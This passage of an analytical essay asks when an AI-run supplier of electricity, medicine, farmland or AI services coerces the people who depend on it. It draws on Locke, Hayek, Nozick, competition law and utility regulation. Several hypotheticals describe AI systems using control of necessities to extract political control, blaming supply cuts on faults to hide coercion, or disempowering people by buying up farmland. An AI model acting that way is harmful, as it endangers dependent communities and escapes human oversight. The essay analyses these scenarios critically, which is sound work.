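Locke considered the demand for political control in his *First Treatise of Government* (1689), which he wrote against Robert Filmer. Filmer had argued that God gave Adam the whole world and with it the right to rule everyone in it. Locke replies in section 42 that even someone who owned all the land could not justly use it to gain power over other people's lives. He holds that a person with no other way to survive has a right to some of what others have to spare, and that using his need to make him a vassal is no more just than threatening him "with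 a Dagger at his Throat".

Locke seems to weaken the point in the next section, where he says that if a rich man did use his land this way, his authority would come from the consent of the beggar, who preferred being his subject to starving. That could mean the bargain was binding, but Locke is still arguing against Filmer that land alone gives nobody authority. He had just compared the bargain to a threat of murder, and in the *Second Treatise* he denies that promises extorted by unjust force are binding, so he probably did not think the beggar's promise was binding.

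In *Venditio*, a short note of 1695, Locke argued that a ship with a spare anchor should charge a ship that has lost all its anchors the same price it would charge one that was not in distress. He also thought a merchant may sell grain to a starving town at the going price there. But he considered the merchant guilty of murder if people die because he sails away when they cannot pay even more, or because he charges so much that they have nothing left to live on.

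Locke therefore allows high prices caused by scarcity, but not an extra charge for desperation. This rule is easier to apply to anchors than to the town's electricity. Ships buy anchors all the time, so anchors have an ordinary price, but the operator may have no customers other than the town. The best evidence of an ordinary price for the electricity might be what the operator charged before the town scrapped its generators.

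### How the accounts judge the four cases

The table applies these views to the four cases. Only some of its entries are verdicts about coercion, because Nozick's proviso concerns property, Olsaretti's account concerns voluntary choice and Pettit's concerns domination.

| Account | Selling a new cure | Buying up an old drug | Raising the price after dependence | Demanding political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
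| Hayek | Probably not coercive | Coercive | Coercive | Coercive |
| Nozick | Allowed | Allowed if others can make more | Allowed unless it breaks a contract | Allowed only with each resident's consent |
| Wertheimer | Not coercive unless the AI has a duty to supply | Coercive if patients had a right to the old terms | Coercive if the operator breaks its word | Coercive if the town has a right to supply |
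| Olsaretti | Patients' choice is not voluntary | Patients' choice is not voluntary | Town's choice is not voluntary | Town's choice is not voluntary |
| Pettit | Domination if patients need repeated doses | Domination | Domination, even before the price rises | Domination, and harder to end |
| Locke | Wrong to let people die because they cannot pay | Wrong to charge extra for their need | Wrong to charge extra for its need | Wrong |

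The new cure is the hardest case. Patients who buy it are much better off than if the AI had never existed, so Hayek and Nozick would probably both accept the price. But Hayek's example of the only available doctor counts against it. If a doctor must save a dying patient for a normal fee, it isn't obvious why an AI that can make the cure for $1,000 may charge $200,000. One possible reason is that inventors need a reward for risky research. This justifies a price that covers the cost of research, including failures, and perhaps a good profit, but it doesn't justify letting someone die who could pay $5,000 and would never have paid more.

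Buying up the old drug looks much worse, because it takes away something patients already had. Yet Nozick's argument about the researcher seems to permit it, since other people are still free to make the drug if it contains only common chemicals. But it may take four years to build and license a factory, and these patients have one year to live. Nozick says others can "easily" possess the materials, but does not discuss how long they would need to turn them into a drug. His proviso would be more plausible if it took replacement time into account, because a purchase that leaves patients without a drug for four years makes them worse off even if anyone is free to build a factory.

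The price rise closely resembles Hayek's oasis, where people also settled expecting a reasonable price, but Hayek's second spring dried up by accident, whereas the operator gave the town a reason to scrap its generators. If the operator planned this from the beginning and concealed it, the charge of coercion is stronger, and the town could also complain of fraud. The charge is weaker if the council knew the price could rise and accepted that risk in return for several years of cheap power, though the town would still be in trouble.

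The demand for political control draws the most agreement. For Hayek and Locke, making people obey is what turns hard bargaining into coercion, even if the town loses no money at a price of 40 and an economist who counted only money might think it had a good deal. Nozick allows adults to give up almost any of their own rights, but a majority on the council could not give up the rights of residents who disagreed.

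Wertheimer's test is less clear here because it depends on what happens if the town refuses. If the operator has no duty to supply electricity, then refusing to sell leaves the town no worse off than it ought to be, whatever the operator wants in return. Blackmail raises the same problem, since someone may threaten to reveal a secret he has a right to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an answer by Stephen White, who argues that the person making the threat wrongly makes the victim responsible for preventing it. Here, the operator would be making the council choose between the town's hospital and its residents' right to choose their own government.

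Hayek says that coercion presupposes a human agent, which raises the question of whether an AI system itself can coerce. If a company uses the AI as a tool, the company is that agent. If the system pursues its own goals, we can still ask whether it would have set the same terms if they had no effect on what the town did. If it cut supply only because a cable had failed, it would have done so anyway. If it chose its terms in order to control the council, it would not have set them without that effect, and the council would have as much reason to object as if a person had chosen them.

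### When AIs buy up the farmland

In the cases so far, the controller wants something from the people who depend on it. AIs might also leave people without necessities while asking for nothing, as in loic 2's example of AIs that buy up farmland. loic 2 gave the example in an argument with Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, distinguishes violent from peaceful human disempowerment. In the peaceful version, people lose most of their share of the world's wealth and power, but AIs neither attack them nor steal from them. He compares people in this position to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom became richer even as they lost their dominance. He also argues that it would be wrong to deny an AI with a sophisticated mind its freedom only because it isn't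 biological.

When loic 2 raised the farmland case, Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, and said it would be equally bad if humans caused it. He thought it unlikely, because AI would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. He said people could live on interest, dividends, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives or the sale of their property, and some would still work in fields such as childcare, where customers prefer a human.

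One commenter replied that society should not make more than 90 percent of people depend on welfare or charity to survive. The commenter expected jobs for people who prefer human workers to be "a rounding error" compared with the number of people who need work, and doubted that people without bargaining power would get much of the new wealth. Another commenter imagined AIs outcompeting people fairly until the AIs owned everything, including the rights to all the water, because nobody had cared enough to guarantee people a minimum.

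Many AIs could each buy a few farms, without coordinating, and together leave people unable to feed themselves. Most accounts of coercion are little help with this case. Wertheimer's test does not apply, because the AIs make no proposal to the people who go hungry. Hayek would compare the effect to that of a flood, because the AIs aren't trying to make anyone do anything. Nozick's proviso is more useful, since it covers owners who worsen other people's position without coordinating. The combined purchases could violate it even though each sale was legal. On Locke's view, the hungry would have a right to the AIs' surplus food, though not necessarily to the land.

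Barnett and loic 2 therefore agree that mass starvation would be terrible and disagree mainly about whether it would happen. Barnett is probably right that a world with advanced AI could afford to feed everyone. Whether it would do so is less certain, because several of the incomes he lists depend on other people's goodwill, and dividends help only if they keep up with the price of food. Most people would also lack the advantages of his aristocrats, who owned land that held coal or that growing cities needed, and who in Britain kept great influence over Parliament for much of the 19th century.

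Barnett's distinction is useful for deciding whether an AI has attacked anyone, but less so for deciding which purchases to allow, because the farmland case can be peaceful until people begin to starve. By then, they might have to take the land back by force.

### When the customer is a country

A similar dispute arises in international law. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered several kinds of pressure on Nicaragua. The United States had armed and trained Nicaraguan rebels. It had also ended economic aid, cut its imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and finally banned trade with the country.

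In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice said that no state may use coercion to interfere in matters that another state has a right to decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy. It ruled that US support for the Nicaraguan rebels broke this rule but that US economic measures against Nicaragua did not. A state may generally stop trading with another whenever it wants, unless it has agreed not to. The two countries had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956, and the court held that the US trade ban violated it.

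The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument took effect in December 2023. The European Commission had proposed it two years earlier, while China was blocking goods from Lithuania over the opening of a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The regulation defines economic coercion by its purpose. A foreign country coerces the EU or one of its members if it restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make them adopt, change or abandon a particular policy, and so interferes with their "legitimate sovereign choices". The foreign country need not have broken a trade agreement.

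Suppose a foreign state controls an AI-run company that supplies much of an EU country's electricity. It offers to renew the contract at the usual price, but only if the country repeals a privacy law. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), refusing to renew would probably be lawful unless a treaty required otherwise. Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, it could well be coercion, because the state would be using the contract to change a law that is the country's own to decide.

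A rule that considers only purpose can cover too much, since countries often use trade to influence one another's policies. The EU therefore also considers how severe the pressure is, whether the foreign country has a habit of interfering, whether it has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. Cutting off a country's electricity in winter would almost certainly count as coercion, but a mild tariff in an ordinary trade dispute might not.

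Purpose can also be hard to prove. Russia blamed a missing turbine when it reduced gas supplies to Germany, and a state whose AI managed another country's power grid could blame maintenance or a software fault. Investigators would need to know whether supplies recovered when that country changed its policy, and whether other customers had the same fault.

The regulation applies to foreign countries and to conduct for which they are responsible. It does not cover a private company acting for its own profit, and it would not cover an AI system pursuing its own goals. A European government facing either would have to use other laws, even if the effect on its citizens was the same as coercion by a foreign country.

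### What depends on calling it coercion

Suppose a storm destroys the town's generators before the town has ever dealt with the operator. The operator then offers a month's electricity for 95, which leaves the town just 5 better off than with no power. The operator didn't cause the storm or promise to help, so by Wertheimer's test it is not coercing the town. But it may be *exploiting* the town, which here means using a much stronger bargaining position to keep most of the gains from a deal.

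If the operator had already agreed to supply emergency power for 40, its demand for 95 would be coercive too. Even a price of 40 might be unjust if the operator owned the local dam only because the state had once taken the river from the town without compensation. A high price can therefore involve bad luck, exploitation, coercion and an older injustice at once.

Some philosophers draw the line between exploitation and coercion elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan McGregor holds that a seller coerces a buyer by taking advantage of the buyer's lack of other sellers and the serious harm the buyer will suffer without a deal. She would say the operator coerces the town after the storm, even with its first offer. The legal economist Robert Hale went further in 1923, arguing that all owners coerce others by withholding their property, and that workers coerce employers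 by withholding their labour. Hale did not mean this as a criticism. But if the operator, the striking repair crew and the shop that wants payment for bread are all coercing someone, we need a reason other than coercion to object to the operator and not to the others.

Courts can set aside a contract that someone signed under duress, as they did for Loral, but they rarely do so only because the price was high. Whether terms were coercive can also affect who gets the blame for accepting them. Residents might reasonably forgive a council that handed over its powers to keep the hospital running, but remove one that did so for a discount.

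Different wrongs also need different remedies. If the operator only exploits the town after the storm, banning the deal would leave the town without power, so capping the price or taxing the profit would be better. If the operator is breaking a promise, the town needs a court that can enforce it quickly. An old injustice over the river may call for returning the dam or paying for it. If the town has simply had bad luck, insurance or emergency aid would help more than a lawsuit.

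Whether an act counts as coercion also affects what the state may do about it, according to Hayek, because he thought the main justification for state coercion was preventing worse coercion. A government that followed him could more easily justify intervening against an operator that demanded control of the council than against AIs that bought farmland and asked for nothing. Yet the farmland purchases could kill more people. Governments that want to prevent such deaths therefore need grounds for acting that don't require a coercer, such as the claim to subsistence that Locke defended.

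Proving coercion may not restore the town's supply. A court that set aside the operator's contract could return the town's money and its right to choose a council. But the town would still need electricity that evening, and the operator could refuse to sell it unless some other rule required the sale.

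## When does the law require an owner to supply?

No general law makes an owner sell to people who need what it owns. American and European courts let even a monopolist choose its customers, with exceptions mainly for rival companies that cannot compete without something the monopolist controls. A town that simply wants electricity usually has to rely on other laws, such as public utility rules.

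### From railway bridges to telephone lines

In the early 1900s, an association of railways owned both railway bridges and the freight-car ferry at St. Louis, so none of the 24 railways that met there could cross the Mississippi without using its property. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court kept the system together because a shared terminal was efficient. But it ordered the association to admit any other railway as an owner on fair terms, and to let railways that did not join use the terminal for a reasonable charge.

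That case involved rivals acting together, which American law treats more strictly than a decision by one company. *Otter Tail* (1973) concerned a single power company that sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its franchises ran out, a few towns decided to run their own local networks. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled against the company four to three. The ruling helped the towns as competitors, since they wanted to replace Otter Tail as the seller of power to their residents.

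Under the *essential-facilities doctrine*, which grew out of these cases, a monopolist must sometimes give rivals access to an input they need and cannot duplicate. A federal appeals court stated the best-known version in 1983, in a case between MCI and AT&T. MCI sold long-distance calls and needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers' telephones. The court said a company in MCI's position must show that a monopolist controls the essential facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it, and that sharing it is feasible.

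### How American courts narrowed the rule

The Supreme Court's leading case on refusing to cooperate with a rival is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the money and ended the arrangement when the smaller one refused. It then wouldn't sell the smaller company tickets for its mountains even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, because a company that turns down profitable sales is probably trying to weaken its rival.

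The Court was much less sympathetic in *Trinko* (2004). A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon was slow to connect its rivals' customers to the local network, and the Court rejected the claim. It warned that forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, that courts are bad at setting prices, and that competitors who have to negotiate with each other may collude. The Court neither accepted nor rejected the essential-facilities doctrine, but it saw no use for the doctrine where access exists, and telecoms regulators could already make Verizon share its network.

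In January 2026 a federal appeals court applied both cases to a health product. AliveCor had made an Apple Watch feature that detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. It relied on heart-rate readings from one of Apple's algorithms. In 2018 Apple introduced a different algorithm, which was more accurate during exercise, and stopped sharing the old readings. AliveCor's feature no longer worked reliably, and the company withdrew it in 2019. Apple launched its own heart-rhythm feature around the time of the change.

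In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (Friedland, 2026), the judges ruled for Apple. AliveCor did not argue that *Aspen Skiing* applied, so its case depended on the old readings being an essential facility. The judges decided they were not, because Apple's own feature did not use them and Apple shared the readings it did use. AliveCor objected that the shared readings supported only a worse product, but the judges replied that the doctrine does not entitle a competitor to whatever would make its product better.

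Some patients with a history of atrial fibrillation did lose a useful feature. A peer-reviewed study had found AliveCor's feature effective for this group, whereas regulators cleared Apple's only for people with no such history. The judges had no reason to weigh that loss, because the case was about competition.

*Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, argues that the decision still preserves too much of the doctrine, because a determined rival can usually find a way around a supposedly essential input, especially if the input is data. This argument is stronger for heart-rate readings than for the only power line into a town. The paper also points out that other American courts recognise a duty to deal only if the monopolist has ended an earlier, profitable relationship.

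### Would the town win?

Suppose the operator charges the town $90,000 a month. A producer in the next county offers cheaper power, and the council wants to resell it to residents over the operator's lines. The table shows how the 1983 test applies to the council and to a resident who only wants a lower bill.

| What the claimant must show | The council as a reseller | A resident |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls an essential facility | Yes, the only lines into town | Yes |
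| A competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it | Probably, if new lines would cost 20 a month and take a year to build | Fails, because a resident is not a competitor |
| The monopolist denies access | Yes, if it will not carry the power or sets an impossible charge | No, because it sells power at 90 |
| Sharing is feasible | Yes, if the lines have room | Nothing to share |

The council's claim is similar to the one in *Otter Tail*. The operator could not answer as Apple did, because it uses the same lines to serve its own customers. Its best defence would be that the lines are full or that outside power would make the grid unstable. If nothing but the operator's AI system could balance the grid, the judge would need an independent expert able to check that defence.

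The council would probably lose in a court that requires an earlier relationship, since the operator has never carried anyone else's power. *Aspen Skiing* would not help much either. The ski company gave up profitable sales, but an operator that raises its price from 40 to 90 earns more, and so does one that keeps the power for a data centre where it is worth more. The exception therefore applies to a controller that gives up money to harm a rival, but not to one that refuses out of greed or indifference.

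A recent case about a food ingredient shows that needing a resource is not enough to win a legal claim to it. Epogee is the only producer of EPG, a plant-based fat substitute. The makers of David protein bars bought Epogee in May 2025, and Epogee stopped selling EPG to three other food companies that used it. In February 2026 a New York court dismissed the three companies' claims, according to Wong-Ervin and colleagues. The companies had not alleged that EPG production would fall, and they had not defined the markets for the foods made with it. Better-prepared plaintiffs might have done both. But if an AI bought the only supplier of an ingredient and used everything itself, customers could not win just by showing that they had no other supplier.

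A court victory might also come too late. AliveCor lost its case more than seven years after Apple stopped sharing the readings, and the town's batteries last 20 days at most, even with strict rationing. A judge can order a company to keep supplying during a lawsuit, but the judge in the EPG case had refused a request for an emergency order the previous June.

### Europe's two tests

The strict European test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a larger publisher to deliver it through its home-delivery network, for a fee. The Court of Justice said the larger publisher could be required to do so only if the network was indispensable. Bronner could sell his paper through shops or by post, and it was not enough that his own delivery network would be uneconomical for such a small newspaper.

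Competitors did better against Microsoft, which had refused to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to make it work smoothly with Windows computers. In 2007 a European court upheld the European Commission's order that Microsoft disclose the information. Some of Microsoft's rivals were still in business, but the law does not require a competitor to wait until it has almost disappeared.

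In February 2025 the Court of Justice went further, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an app from the energy company Enel that helped drivers find and reserve charging stations. Italy's competition authority fined Google over €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). The press release on the Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that such a refusal can be illegal even if access would merely make the app more attractive. Conventus Law's *Italy the administrative court of appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports that the Italian courts have since upheld the authority's decision.

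The European Commission has now written this distinction into its policy. On 3 September 2026 it adopted its first guidelines on how dominant companies exclude competitors and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, a comment by the law firm White & Case, describes the final version as a compromise that relies less on presumptions than the 2024 draft. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

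Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), the strict test covers an input that a dominant company developed solely for its own use. A rival must show that the input has no real or potential substitute, even a worse one, and that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the rival. The Commission also considers how long the rival would need to duplicate the input, so replacement time matters in law as well as in bargaining. The rival need not prove that the input is indispensable if the company developed it for others to use, or if a law or contract already limits the company's freedom to refuse.

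If the town were in Europe, an operator that built its lines only to sell its own power could ask for the strict test. It could do the same if it had bought the lines in a competitive sale, since the European Commission treats such a purchase like building them. But if a law already gave other producers a right to use the lines, the council would have to meet the easier test.

Scholars disagree about whether the Court was right to relax the rule. *Landmark judgment in refusal to deal doctrine* argues that the Android Auto case puts *Bronner* in doubt even for outright refusals. Stylianou (2026), in *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto*, thinks the Court had good intentions but may have moved "too far too fast". Rivals can now obtain access more easily under European law than under American law, but customers benefit only if those rivals offer them something better.

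### Access at what price?

Even a rival with a right of access may not be able to lower the town's bill. Suppose the operator spends 20 a month: 15 to generate the power and 5 to run the lines. The producer in the next county can also generate the town's power for 15. If the operator charges the producer 75 to use the lines, the delivered power costs 90, the same price the operator was asking.

The operator could defend the charge of 75 with the economists William Baumol and Robert Willig's argument that an owner should recover the cost of providing access plus the profit it loses when a rival takes the customer, which here is 5 plus 70. A producer that could generate the power for 10 could pay the charge and still win the town's business at 85, so the charge does not keep out more efficient rivals. But the town would still pay most of the monopoly profit. In 1994 the Privy Council in London,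 then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, allowed the country's main telephone company to demand such a charge from a rival.

European officials have also had to argue about price. After the Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose its information, Microsoft asked for royalties that the Commission considered unreasonable. In 2008 the Commission fined the company another €899 million, which a court later reduced to €860 million. A judge or official who orders access therefore has to set a price or be ready to review one.

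### Rules that protect customers

Public-utility law regulates prices directly. A utility usually has to serve everyone in its area at reasonable rates, without favouring some customers over others, and needs a regulator's permission to stop service. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain elevators charged. Nine firms controlled the elevators, and much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through them. The Court relied on a 17th-century English rule that the owner of a port's only public wharf could charge no more than a reasonable fee.

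Regulators commonly allow a utility to recover its running costs plus a return on its investment. If the operator has running costs of $20,000 a month and has invested $2 million, an allowed return of 9 percent a year adds $15,000 a month, so the town pays $35,000 a month. The operator could not drop the town to supply a data centre that offered more. Utility regulation protects the town much better than the essential-facilities doctrine does, and residents don't have to be the operator's competitors to benefit.

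A utility can still disconnect people who do not pay, although many American states restrict this in winter. Regulators also rely on the company for much of their information about costs, and a company that earns a generous return on investment has a reason to build more than customers need. The larger gap is that utility rules cover only businesses that lawmakers have decided to treat as utilities. Lawmakers have not done so for companies that sell access to AI models, even if a hospital depends on one.

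European competition law can also protect customers who are overcharged, because it forbids dominant companies to impose unfair prices. Under *United Brands* (1978), officials ask whether the price is far above cost. If it is, they ask whether it is unfair in itself or compared with the prices of competing products. The European Commission's new guidelines do not cover unfair prices, but these remain illegal. According to JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance*, European authorities have recently shown more interest in unfair pricing in digital markets.

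The case of the drug company Aspen Pharmacare shows what the rule can achieve. Aspen had bought several old cancer medicines and raised their prices in Europe, often by several hundred percent. When some national authorities resisted, it threatened to withdraw the medicines. The Commission began investigating in 2017, and in 2021 Aspen agreed to cut the prices of six medicines by 73 percent on average for ten years. It also promised to keep supplying them for at least five years, which was important because a company limited to a low price could otherwise stop selling.

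American competition law has no equivalent rule. Judge Friedland notes that the Supreme Court has defended the chance to charge monopoly prices as a reward for taking risks. An American company that lawfully gained control of a medicine can usually charge what it likes unless another law stops it.

A government can issue a *compulsory licence* for a patented medicine, which lets someone else make it without the patent owner's consent in return for a payment. World Trade Organization rules normally require an attempt to negotiate first, but governments can waive this in an emergency. In 2012 India gave Natco a licence to make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's supply. The licence capped Natco's price at 8,880 rupees and required it to pay Bayer a 6 percent royalty.

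European competition law would rarely require a drug company to license its intellectual property to a generic manufacturer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that asks for access to intellectual property generally has to offer something new, but a generic manufacturer wants to make the same drug.

A licence would help patients get the AI's new cure only if another company could make it. The AI might keep part of its manufacturing process secret, and a patent licence would not reveal that part. Poor countries may also lack suitable factories. Rwanda told the World Trade Organization in July 2007 that it wanted to import HIV drugs made under a Canadian compulsory licence. The first shipment left Canada in September 2008, 14 months later, which would be too late for patients with a year to live.

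### Does forced sharing discourage building?

In a 1990 article, the Harvard law professor Phillip Areeda criticised the essential-facilities doctrine as "an epithet in need of limiting principles". He feared that companies would build less if they had to share what worked, and that rivals would wait to use it instead of building their own. He also thought customers gain little when two companies share a monopoly and charge the same high price. He believed a court should never order sharing that it cannot explain or supervise.

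Suppose four companies each spend 100 trying to develop a new kind of power plant, and only one succeeds. The winner has to earn at least 400 for such attempts to be worthwhile on average. If a court lets rivals use the winner's plant at a price based on the 100 it cost, investors will not fund the next four attempts.

The price could include the cost of likely failures, although nobody knows that cost exactly. The objection is also weaker for an ordinary power line, which rarely fails to work and often has customers before it is built. A regulated return can cover that investment without letting the owner charge whatever the town will pay. Another reply, from Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller in 2008, is that much of the value of infrastructure comes from what other people do with it, and its owner has little reason to take that into account. Refusing access may therefore prevent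 more investment than it protects.

Areeda's warning about supervision is harder to answer if courts have to supervise alone. It is a good reason to give the job to a regulator with engineers and accountants, as most countries do for electricity. His warning about incentives applies most strongly to new AI models, whose developers spend heavily without knowing whether the result will be useful.

### Should AI companies have to treat rivals equally?

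AI companies have openly cut off competitors, but they could also keep supplying them with worse service. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, the economist Gaston Besanson (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model while competing with the customers who build products on it. The company can give those customers slower responses or fewer features than its own product gets.

Suppose slower service for rivals brings the company 1,000 new users, each worth $40 a month in profit. Some rivals leave, and the company loses $25,000 a month in access fees. It gains $15,000 overall, so it slows them down. In Besanson's model, the company does this when

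a × m × u × (1 − u + r) > p × k × e / q.

On the left, a is how much a product's quality depends on the AI model, m is the profit margin on the company's own product, u is that product's market share, and r is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, k is the chance that a rival uses the service, e is how strongly that chance responds to quality, and q is the quality that rivals get. The left side is the benefit of winning customers from rivals, and the right side is the access revenue the company puts at risk. The company is therefore most tempted to provide bad service when its own product is profitable and rivals would keep using the service anyway.

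Besanson extends the model to two periods. The company offers good service at first, waits until customers have built their products around its AI model, and then lowers the quality until they are just willing to stay. The town faced the same danger once it had scrapped its generators, except that here the company gains by lowering quality.

Besanson's model is more useful for explaining the temptation than for measuring it. For Google, he sets a at 0.8, m at 0.4 and the number of rivals at 20. With these values, the left side cannot exceed about 0.08, whatever the market shares are. The quality gap is the difference between the two sides under his baseline assumptions, so the formula cannot produce the gap of 0.27 that he reports for Google. His figures are unreliable even for the rough comparison of risks he intends. The model also assumes a single supplier, and Besanson accepts that software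 for switching between AI models weakens the temptation. As of April 2026, he knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave its own coding tool better service than competing tools.

The remedy first appeared in an essay with the same main title. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes duties called "Neutral Inference" for a company that many products depend on and that competes with those products. The company would have to give similar customers the same quality of service as its own products and offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms. When its AI chooses between outside tools, the company would also have to keep records that auditors could check for favouritism.

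Auditors could send the same requests through the company's own product and its paid service for developers, then compare the results. Besanson and Celani suggest an investigation if the slowest response times or the rates of refused requests differ by more than 15 percent for a week without a good explanation. The duties would be easier to use than the 1983 test because a customer would not have to prove that the AI model was indispensable. But they mainly address differences in how customers are treated, so they would not stop a company from raising its price by the same amount for every hospital.

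The European Commission is already working on some of these questions. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta's policy on other AI companies' access to WhatsApp, according to Network Law Review's *Competition Stories Two*. In January 2026 the Commission began a separate process to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI services. The draft measures cover features including voice activation and information about what the user is doing, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission reviews Android DMA rules on interoperability*. The Brussels Times' *EU demands deeper Android access for rival AI under tough new rules* (2026) reports that the Commission asked for comments on the draft by 13 May.

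### Restraint and safety

The law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks regulators are trying to punish harm before it happens. He studied partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, and considers them a sensible exchange of money and computers for expertise. Developers usually work with several large companies, so a refusal by one is less likely to shut them out. He adds that digital leaders can fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared.

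This is a good argument against imposing broad duties on a young industry with several strong competitors, but it is weaker for necessities. People who disliked their Nokia phones could buy another brand the same day, whereas a town cannot wait several years for a better power company. Barnett also focuses mostly on investments and partnerships, so his evidence does not show how a company would treat a hospital that relied on its model. It would be reasonable to leave most AI services alone and impose duties where an interruption could kill people.

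Safety is another reason to limit access. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a company may refuse to connect an app if no template exists for that kind of app and connecting it would compromise the platform's security. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, objects that the Android measures would give "inherently unpredictable" AI systems deep access. An assistant that can read messages and control other apps could do much more damage than the charging-station app in the Android Auto case.

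Besanson allows for this by adding a fourth duty, which applies to companies that reserve their strongest model for selected partners. These companies would have to publish their reason, include everyone with a similar legitimate need and explain what would allow a wider release. His example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to only about 12 partners in April 2026 because it could find and exploit security flaws. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. He judged that Anthropic met all three conditions.

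These conditions would make a false safety excuse harder to maintain, because a company would have to explain why a careful competitor was more dangerous than a careful partner. An auditor would still have to judge whether the danger was real, and might need access to the restricted model to do so.

### Who would be the defendant?

Courts do not currently recognise an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can sue one. If a company uses the system, the company is the defendant, and it could not avoid an order to supply by showing that no employee had decided to refuse.

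An AI that acted on its own goals would be harder to bring to court. European competition law applies to any "undertaking", which the Court of Justice defines as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status. That definition might cover an AI that sold electricity on its own behalf. But the Commission must address a fine to a legal person, so it would have to find someone who owned or ran the system.

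The AI might act through a company with no human owners. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already lets someone set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave the company. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. It would at least give a court a named defendant with a bank account. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would have a similar effect, because a court could take property that an AI owned.

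If nobody admitted to owning the AI, a court might still act against the property it used. Maritime courts have long let creditors sue a ship itself, and can order officers to seize and sell it. Lawmakers could allow a similar action against a power plant or the computers that ran the AI. This may be the most useful approach to an AI that is not motivated by money, since a fine would not change its behaviour.

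An administrator who took over an AI-run plant would need engineers or another AI able to operate it. When the British energy company Bulb collapsed in 2021, a court appointed administrators to run it, and its customers kept their gas and electricity. But Bulb's staff were still at work, and other companies generated the power it sold.

### When the state needs the defendant

Officials may hesitate to enforce the law against a company they depend on. In 2012 American prosecutors agreed not to put the bank HSBC on trial after it admitted failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money. Congressional investigators later found that senior officials had overruled a recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. Dependence weakened enforcement but did not prevent it, since HSBC still paid $1.9 billion.

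A supplier can also threaten the government in return. In June 2025, after President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies, Musk announced that SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to send astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX would have lost valuable contracts by carrying it out. An AI system that did not need the government's money would have had less reason to back down.

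A government needs legal power to take over a supplier. President Truman seized most American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Lawmakers could decide before an emergency who may take over a power plant, for how long and with what compensation. If they waited until a dispute had started, the operator could threaten to cut the power before they voted.

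Suppose an operator overcharges a region by $50 million a year, and enforcing a court order to take control of its plants would cut off the region's power for a week, at a cost of $400 million. A government that considered only these costs would tolerate up to eight years of overcharging rather than enforce the order. If a trained crew could restore power within a day, the interruption would cost about $57 million, and enforcement would pay for itself in 14 months. The operator can make the same calculation, so it may comply without the government having to send in the crew.
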